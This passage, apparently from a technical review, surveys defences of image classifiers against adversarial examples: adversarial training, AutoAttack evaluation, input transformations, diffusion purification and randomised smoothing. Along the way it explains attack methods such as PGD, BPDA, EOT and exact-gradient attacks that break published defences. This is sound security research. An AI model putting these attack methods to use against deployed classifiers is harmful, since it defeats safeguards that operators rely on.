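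A simple remedy is to stop training early. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them with PGD after each pass through the training data, and keeps the version of the model that classifies them most accurately. Adding training images helps more, and since 2021 most of the added images have come from image generators such as diffusion models. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of real and synthetic images used to train a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only the real CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

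Most leading models also use a different loss, called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( F(x) ‖ F(x + δ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the answer is right. The developer balances the two terms with β.

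Raising β improves robustness only up to a point. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites work from 2025 showing that some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate in TRADES make the model's gradients less useful to an attacker, so tests with ordinary attacks overstate its robustness.

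### The standard test

Early evaluations were often much too easy. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but tested only against FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, leaving a classifier no information about what it originally showed.

Most researchers now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

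- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual training loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses a loss based on ratios between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a model cannot blunt the attack just by being overconfident. The attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again for nine labels.
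- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless.

The choice of attack used for testing changes which defences seem to work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 85.04% on clean images, 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Adding the paper's own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. An older module, CAS, raised accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD but lowered it by 0.9 under AutoAttack.

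AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure, so a defence can happen to resist it without being robust. RobustBench therefore also lists the best known result for each model, including results from attacks designed for that model. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to a trained network, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adapted attack. A network based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation on each input because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more work.

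Even ordinary adversarially trained models can be less robust than their AutoAttack figures suggest. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled their own sets of attacks, which matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under the L∞ distance and on at least 12 of 13 under L2.

### From 44% to 74%

The table shows how CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of about 8/255 have changed. All rows except the last come from RobustBench as of April 2026.

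| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, Wu, Song and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

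In 2018, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and stronger attacks in the years since have lowered that by less than two percentage points. Most defences of the period did far worse. Four others on the leaderboard, from 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

The 2018 network did considerably better against attackers without access to its parameters. Its accuracy was 64.2% against PGD attacks built on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against attacks built on a copy given only ordinary training.

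The 2024 model still ranked first on the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The leaderboard listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in both April and July, none of them published after 2024. It does not include the vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues, which has a higher score than the 2024 model. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with a smaller vision transformer by training it to match the activations of a diffusion model.

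Progress has slowed, from 22 points in the first two years to about nine in the next five. Attackers still succeed on one image in four, even though the images are tiny and have only ten possible labels.

### Would more scale finish the job?

The team behind the 2024 model tried to predict how far scaling could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked images:

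loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). Adding parameters and data shrinks the first two terms but not E. Both E and B are lower when the synthetic images look more like real ones.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of compute, scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

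Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed. This would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, they examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

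Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. For example, one picture of a horse had stopped looking like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid, and in 39% of those the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. At this resolution, a budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes large enough to change the correct answer, and a classifier that still gave the original label would arguably be wrong. With the invalid images removed, the best model's robust accuracy is 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

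The match between the two 90% figures may point to a real ceiling, but neither figure is firm. The forecast extrapolates a very long way from one family of networks, and the vision transformers that later beat the record belong to another. The human figure comes from three members of the research team, who were shown images optimised to fool a network. It therefore measures how often such attacks spoil the picture, not how people would fare against attacks aimed at them. Wherever the ceiling lies, today's models are far below it, and computing power alone will not close the gap at any affordable price. Even current models are commonly trained with ten attack steps, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

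### What it costs in clean accuracy

A clean accuracy of 93.68% does not seem high compared with that of undefended models. Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in *VanillaBench* for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, across three image datasets.

The 98 models trained for the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 have an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, 12 points below the best undefended model's 99.50%. Much of that gap comes from the choice of network rather than the defence, so Bunzel also compared each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture, which reduced the average gap to 7.6 points. The matched gap is mostly larger on harder tasks. It is 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, where the budget is half as big. Only two models did better than their undefended counterparts,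 each by 0.4 points.

The matched figures are approximate because, for about half the models, nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture and Bunzel had to use a related one. When he kept only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to 14 points, while the gap on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. The comparison may also make the defended models look better than they should, since many of them were trained on millions of synthetic images that their undefended counterparts were not trained on.

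Newer models lose less accuracy on ordinary images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended one. They still misclassify more than six images in every hundred, compared with one in two hundred for the undefended model. For an operator who expects few attacks, the main effect of the defence would be more errors on ordinary images.

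### Larger budgets, other distances and unforeseen changes

All these results depend on the attacker keeping to the kind and size of change used in training. In the 100-feature example, the retrained classifier withstands any ε below 0.32, though it was trained with an ε of only 0.06. Deep networks tolerate less beyond the ε used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ε = 0.3. It still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack at that ε, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger values.

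The size of the budget also affects which defence looks best, because accuracy falls at different rates in different models. Scionis and colleagues measured robust accuracy over a range of budgets. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard budget, all ten of the ImageNet models they tested under L∞ shifted by at least two places in the ranking. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 defences moved by at least five places. The top entry on a leaderboard may therefore not be the best choice for a buyer who doesn't know how large a change real attackers will make.

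Training against attacks limited in one distance only partly protects against attacks limited in another. Huang and colleagues tested models trained for L∞ on attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can concentrate that budget on a few pixels and change them by much more than the 8/255 allowed in training, although spreading it evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would change each by only about 2.3/255. A large network with 70.69% robust accuracy under L∞ had 69.78% under this L2 attack. A network of the same architecture trained for L2 has 84.97%, according to the leaderboard figures that Wu, Song and colleagues quote, so training for the wrong distance lowered robust accuracy by about 15 points. A modified version of the L∞ network gained 0.4 points under L∞, the usual benchmark, but lost 1.1 under L2.

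L∞ training can make a classifier more vulnerable to changes in just a few values. The original classifier spread its weight over all 100 features, so an attacker who could alter only one had to move it by 5 to cancel the score of 0.5. The retrained classifier relies on ten features and has a score of 0.32, so moving one of them by 3.2 is enough. Scionis and colleagues warn that deep models trained against dense changes may likewise be much weaker against sparse ones, and that the available benchmarks do not cover this.

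Newer evidence supports the view that developers don't need to predict the attacker's algorithm. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compared adversarial training with purification, which tries to clean each image before classifying it. Adversarially trained models were more consistently robust when the attack algorithm changed but the L∞ budget stayed the same. They did worse when the attack altered images in a new way.

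Accidental damage is a milder test than a new kind of attack because nobody has chosen it to defeat the model. In *Generalist++* (2025), a standard adversarially trained network classified 75.20% of images correctly on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur, fog and similar faults. A comparable network from Gonçalves and colleagues scored 85% on clean images, so the faults lowered accuracy by roughly ten points. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Some defences had improved on average across the attacks, but the models did worse than random guessing against the worst of them.

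## Can altering the input remove an attack?

Altering the input requires neither a new model nor a list of the changes the model should withstand. But the transformation has to destroy the attacker's change and still leave enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise.

### Rounding, smoothing and rebuilding

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. With one bit there are two levels, 0 and 1, and any value below 0.5 becomes 0. Suppose an attacker raises two pixels by 0.30. A pixel at 0.15 goes up to 0.45, which still rounds to 0, so the change disappears. A pixel at 0.35 goes up to 0.65 and rounds to 1. Without the attack it would have become 0, so rounding turns a change of 0.30 into a change of 1.

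The effect of rounding depends on the images. In scanned digits most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so one-bit rounding removes almost all of such an attack. Photographs have pixels at every brightness. If the values are spread evenly, a rise of 0.30 carries 30% of the pixels across the threshold, and each of those moves by 1, so the average rise is still 0.30. Finer rounding gives the same result. With three bits the levels are 1/7 apart, and a rise of 8/255 moves about 22% of pixels up one level, for an average rise of 0.22 × 1/7, or 8/255 again. In such photographs, rounding concentrates the change in fewer pixels but doesn't reduce its average size.

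Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small square around it. If the attacker turns one grey pixel white, the middle of the nine values in a 3 by 3 square hardly moves. If the attacker brightens all nine by 0.03, the middle value rises by 0.03 too. Smoothing therefore works best against attacks that change a few scattered pixels. (Feature squeezing uses rounding and smoothing as well, but to detect attacks.)

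JPEG compression describes each 8 by 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most coarsely, which discards much of the detail that attacks tend to use.

Two more elaborate methods rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and looks for the picture z that minimises

(misfit between z and x on the kept pixels) + λ · TV(z),

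where TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Speckles increase TV(z) and contribute little to the fit, so they vanish, while strong edges survive. Image quilting discards every original pixel. It looks up each small patch of the image in a database of patches from clean photographs, takes a similar one, and joins the replacements along the least visible seams. The attacker has not touched any pixel in the result, but can still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

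### How well they worked against attackers who did not know about them

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested these methods, except median smoothing, on ImageNet. They added a fifth, which averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of the image. They attacked with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels.

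In the grey-box setting, the attacker had the network's parameters but did not know about the transformation, so the attacks were static. The network classified 76% of clean images correctly, and without a defence the attacks nearly always succeeded. Cropping raised accuracy on attacked images to between 40% and 60%, while total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to between 30% and 40%.

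Training the network on transformed images helped a great deal. In a black-box test, with attacks built against the ordinary network, quilting stopped 80–90% of them. The best combination of methods correctly classified about 71% of attacked images, compared with 75% of clean ones. Some of this protection may come from using a different network, since attacks built against one model transfer only partly to another.

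In the next test, the attacker also had access to the retrained networks, but still not to the transformation. Rounding and JPEG compression did poorly in this test. The table gives the accuracy of the other three transformations and of ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 method that trains a network on FGSM attacks made against several models.

| Defence | Clean images | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
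|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of the other systems.

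Guo and colleagues expected their best methods, quilting and total variation minimisation, to hold up against better-informed attackers as well. Quilting picks patches from a list, a step with no useful gradient, and total variation minimisation solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. Both also make random choices, so the attacker needs a change that works for many possible outputs. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They dismissed median smoothing because an attacker can compute gradients through it, and criticised adversarial training because the same is true of the trained network.

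### Obfuscated gradients

A system with useless gradients can still make all the errors it made before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to find those errors and described three ways a defence can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because of a step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary with the defence's random choices, so a single sample misleads the attacker. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in succession, because the gradient is then a product of many factors and may shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

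For shattered gradients they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A graph of one-bit rounding is flat except for a single jump, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule passes that zero back to the attacker. However, most transformations are meant to return a picture much like the original, T(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore pretend that T has a slope of 1:

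∇ₓ L(θ, T(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(θ, z, y), evaluated at z = T(x)

The attacker applies the transformation T to the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original. If T is not close to the identity, the attacker can substitute a smooth function that resembles it. The attacker uses this substitute only to compute the gradient, and still uses the real T to produce the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. Gradients from this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

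Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. The attacker maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(θ, T(x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(θ, T(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(θ, Tᵢ(x), y)

T₁ to T_k are k random draws of the transformation, redrawn at every step. The attacker has to know the distribution the transformations are drawn from, but not which ones will be drawn next. If T is random and has no useful gradient, as in quilting, the attacker uses BPDA within each term of the sum.

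### Nine defences from one conference

The study applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence came with evidence that it resisted white-box attackers. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Defence | How it works | Designers' robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the study | Attack used |
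|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Crop, round, compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Sets random activations to zero | – | 0% | EOT |
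| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | – | 55% | BPDA |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags unusual activations | – | 5% | High-confidence attack |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on attacks | 46% | 47% | PGD |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks, some from an earlier model | 16% | 15% | Iterative attack |

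Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training and did not obfuscate gradients.

Random resizing shows that randomness can make a defence look much harder to attack than it is. The defence resizes the image to one of 32 sizes and then picks its position within a slightly larger frame, giving about 12,500 combinations. Its designers called an attack over a large number of these combinations "computationally impossible". But EOT needs only a small sample of them at each step, and it succeeded on every image, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count.

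Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The combination had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but an attack using BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

In their own tests, attacks transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, although the white-box attack, which should be at least as strong, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs of obscured gradients. The others are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on those changes still fails on some images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue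 in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences obscure their gradients without showing any of the five signs. The absence of the signs therefore does not prove that a defence's gradients are sound, although many designers later treated it as proof.

### Purification with generative models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are early examples of purification, which uses a model of natural images to replace a suspicious image with a natural one. It assumes that adversarial examples are unnatural. Athalye and colleagues searched the images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce and found some that closely resembled the original digits but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect purifier would have left these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN altered them slightly, which made many of the attacks fail. The BPDA attack that worked around this succeeded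 only 45% of the time.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, gave purification a second chance. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the attacked image x′:

x(t\*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise

Here t\* is the length of the noising process, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

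With the usual settings, t\* = 0.1 makes α about 0.90, and the noise on a typical pixel is about five times as large as an attack of 8/255. That noise alone would not mask the attack. For a linear classifier with equal-sized weights on a CIFAR-10 image, the attack would still move the score about ten times as far as the noise would, because random noise mostly cancels out across pixels. The protection depends on the denoising, which replaces the fine detail using what the model learned about natural images.

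Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this bound grows with t\*. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the object.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, reached 65.24% under the same attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks it had not been prepared for. Its accuracy was 55.0% against an attack that bends the image slightly, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on L∞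 attacks.

### Why memory limits made it look stronger

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the whole process. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, and DiffPure runs a deep network so many times that these results soon exceed a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles both equations.

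Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, obtained gradients from a shortened version of the process with fewer, larger denoising steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with EOT, leaving 63.60%. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

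BPDA broke the defences of 2018, but it does little against diffusion purifiers. It relies on small changes in the original image carrying over to the transformed image, and a diffusion purifier redraws that kind of detail. Treating the purifier's slope as 1 therefore gives the attacker a poor direction to follow.

Gradient checkpointing makes exact gradients feasible to compute. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the step's intermediate values when backpropagation reaches it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested this in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Running time doubled and memory use stayed constant, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. Exact gradients reduced the purifier's robust accuracy to 6.08%, from 54.90% in the original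 BPDA test. They reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet to 22%.

Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations for diffusion purifiers. In some, rounding made the time steps in the backward pass differ slightly from those in the forward pass. Others left out part of the path from the image to the output, or averaged too few random samples.

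### Why randomness did too

Purifying the same image gives a different result each time, so an attacked image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the label is wrong 20% of the time, a test that purifies the image once will usually count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting a wrong label at least once. An operator who purifies it 50 times and takes the most common label will almost always get the right one.

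*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not on others. Testing each image once overstated DiffPure's resistance to ten submissions of the same image by 17.9 percentage points. When Kassis and colleagues also counted repeated tries and used corrected gradients, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies recovered some of the loss.

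Randomness can also defeat EOT. Suppose brightening a pixel would make the classifier misread one purified copy, but darkening it would be needed for another. The two gradients cancel when EOT averages them, and the attack stalls. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving the most weight to copies that share a weakness.

Careless tests can also make a defence look too weak. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) added a loss that disrupts denoising at intermediate steps, and reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran the same attack but averaged the results for each finished image over 50 purifications, and found 61.57%. They warn that stopping at the first wrong label can count an unlucky purification as a successful attack.

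These are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Test | Source of gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Step by step, with an extra loss | 46.88% |
| The same attack, judged by Du and colleagues, 2026 | Step by step, with an extra loss | 61.57% |
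| Du and colleagues, 2026 | BPDA | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 41.76% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation, which put the figure at 45.83%. Most of the tests in the table used only about 500 images because strong attacks are slow. Lee and Kim took 200 steps per image and averaged over 20 purifications at each step, or 4,000 gradient computations per image.

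When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with an equivalent process that had no randomness after the initial noise, robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. But better attacks later brought the random version down to nearly the same level, so much of the original gap between the two versions was probably due to their attack handling randomness poorly.

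Some papers from 2026 still use the old figures and methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares its random defence with a figure of 71.29% for DiffPure. *TARO* (2026) tests a new purifier with a one-step approximation of the gradient and 20 attack steps. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because exact gradients take too much computation. The robustness figures in the last two papers may therefore fall as DiffPure's did.

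### What is left once the attacker knows

Attackers can optimise through every kind of transformation described here, so there is little case left for rounding, compression and quilting. Attacks can be assumed fragile only if they were made without accounting for the transformation.

Diffusion purification retains some robustness. Its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about 42%, close to the 44% of the PGD-trained network from 2018 but far below the 74% of today's best adversarially trained models. DiffPure needs no retraining and has higher clean accuracy than the 2018 network, at 93% when it averages 50 purifications.

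Purification has held up much better against small L2 attacks. With a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% accuracy under attack, and a later attack using exact gradients left 77.65%, though with 50 purifications per image instead of one. A likely reason is that these attacks are smaller. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times that budget. Purification seems to remove sufficiently small changes even when the attacker knows about it, but it lacks the certificates available for some methods that classify noisy copies.

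Larger or smoother changes can survive purification. Kassis and colleagues spread gradual changes over neighbouring pixels, without the usual limit on distance from the original image, and reduced accuracy to about 0% even against a majority vote. They argue that the attack steers the diffusion model itself into generating an image that the classifier gets wrong. The purifier is also a neural network, so an attacker can exploit its errors as well as the classifier's. It also needs to be trained on the right kind of image. Du and colleagues found that a purifier trained on photographs of food left only 7.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.48% for one trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

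The results of Guo and colleagues still hold against attackers who don't know about the transformation. Processing that takes little compute restored the right label for roughly a third to a half of the adversarial images that the network would otherwise have misclassified, and for more after retraining. That is useful against someone who reuses attacks built for another system. But keeping the transformation secret is a weak safeguard, because only a few are common and an attacker can use EOT to average over the likely ones. Operators who paraphrase text prompts before passing them to a language model face a similar risk.

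## When does adding noise to the input give a guarantee?

Diffusion purifiers add noise to the input, and better attacks kept lowering their measured accuracy. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated distance can change the answer. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest guarantee such a proof can support.

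### The theorem

Let C be the network that classifies each copy, and let η be Gaussian noise: a separate random number for every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier G returns the label that C is most likely to give a noisy copy:

G(x) = the label c for which P( C(x + η) = c ) is largest

Suppose C labels noisy copies of x as A with probability at least p_A, and gives them any other single label with probability at most p_B, where p_B is no larger than p_A. Then G(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose L2 size is below the certified radius

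R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the distribution lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to an L2 change of that size could turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixel values by about nine brightness levels each, and G would still output A. If C labelled only 90% of the copies A and the rest B, the radius would be 0.64.

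### Why it holds

With two labels, A and B, an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so C must return many of the same labels as before.

To see how far the probability of A can fall, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible C that still labels the original cloud A with probability p_A. The worst case turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which answers B for everything on the far side. (The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.) After the move, this classifier answers A with probability

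Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 size of δ. In the example, a change of size 1.0 is two standard deviations, so the probability of A drops from 99% to Φ(0.326), or 63%. A still wins the vote. At a size of 1.16 the probability reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends.

Because such a worst case can exist, no proof that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a larger radius. A given network's true radius may be much larger than the certified one.

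Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing a linear classifier with two labels leaves its answers unchanged and certifies a radius equal to the input's exact distance from the boundary. In the 100-feature example, with weights of ±0.1 and a score of 0.5, the input lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from the boundary. The attack that shifts every feature by 0.06 has an L2 size of 0.6, so it still succeeds. Smoothing therefore measures a linear classifier's robustness without increasing it. It can make a deep network more robust, because the vote over noisy copies of an image outweighs small regions of wrong answers nearby.

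### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to find the likely winner, then classify 100,000 new copies to count how often that label comes up. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is one half or less, the system abstains.

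A small sample gives a conservative bound. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the bound on p_A is about 0.911, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.67. With the same rate of agreement among 10,000 copies, the radius is 1.11.

Large radii need a p_A very close to 1, which takes a great many samples to establish. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/n), and this limits the radius:

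| Copies, all with the same label | Largest radius that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

A certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates that need no sampling, argues that this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more copies. The second claim is weak because doubling the number of copies cuts the chance to one in a million without reducing the largest radius.

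### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike robust accuracy, it cannot fall when someone finds a better attack, though sampling error may make it slightly too high. Only correct labels count, because a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

An ordinary network does badly on such noisy images, since noise with σ = 0.5 is far larger than the attacks it protects against, so Cohen and colleagues trained C on noisy images. Raising σ extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.0. But at σ = 0.25 the system could not certify any image at radius 1.0, because the largest radius it could certify was 3.81 × 0.25, or about 0.95.

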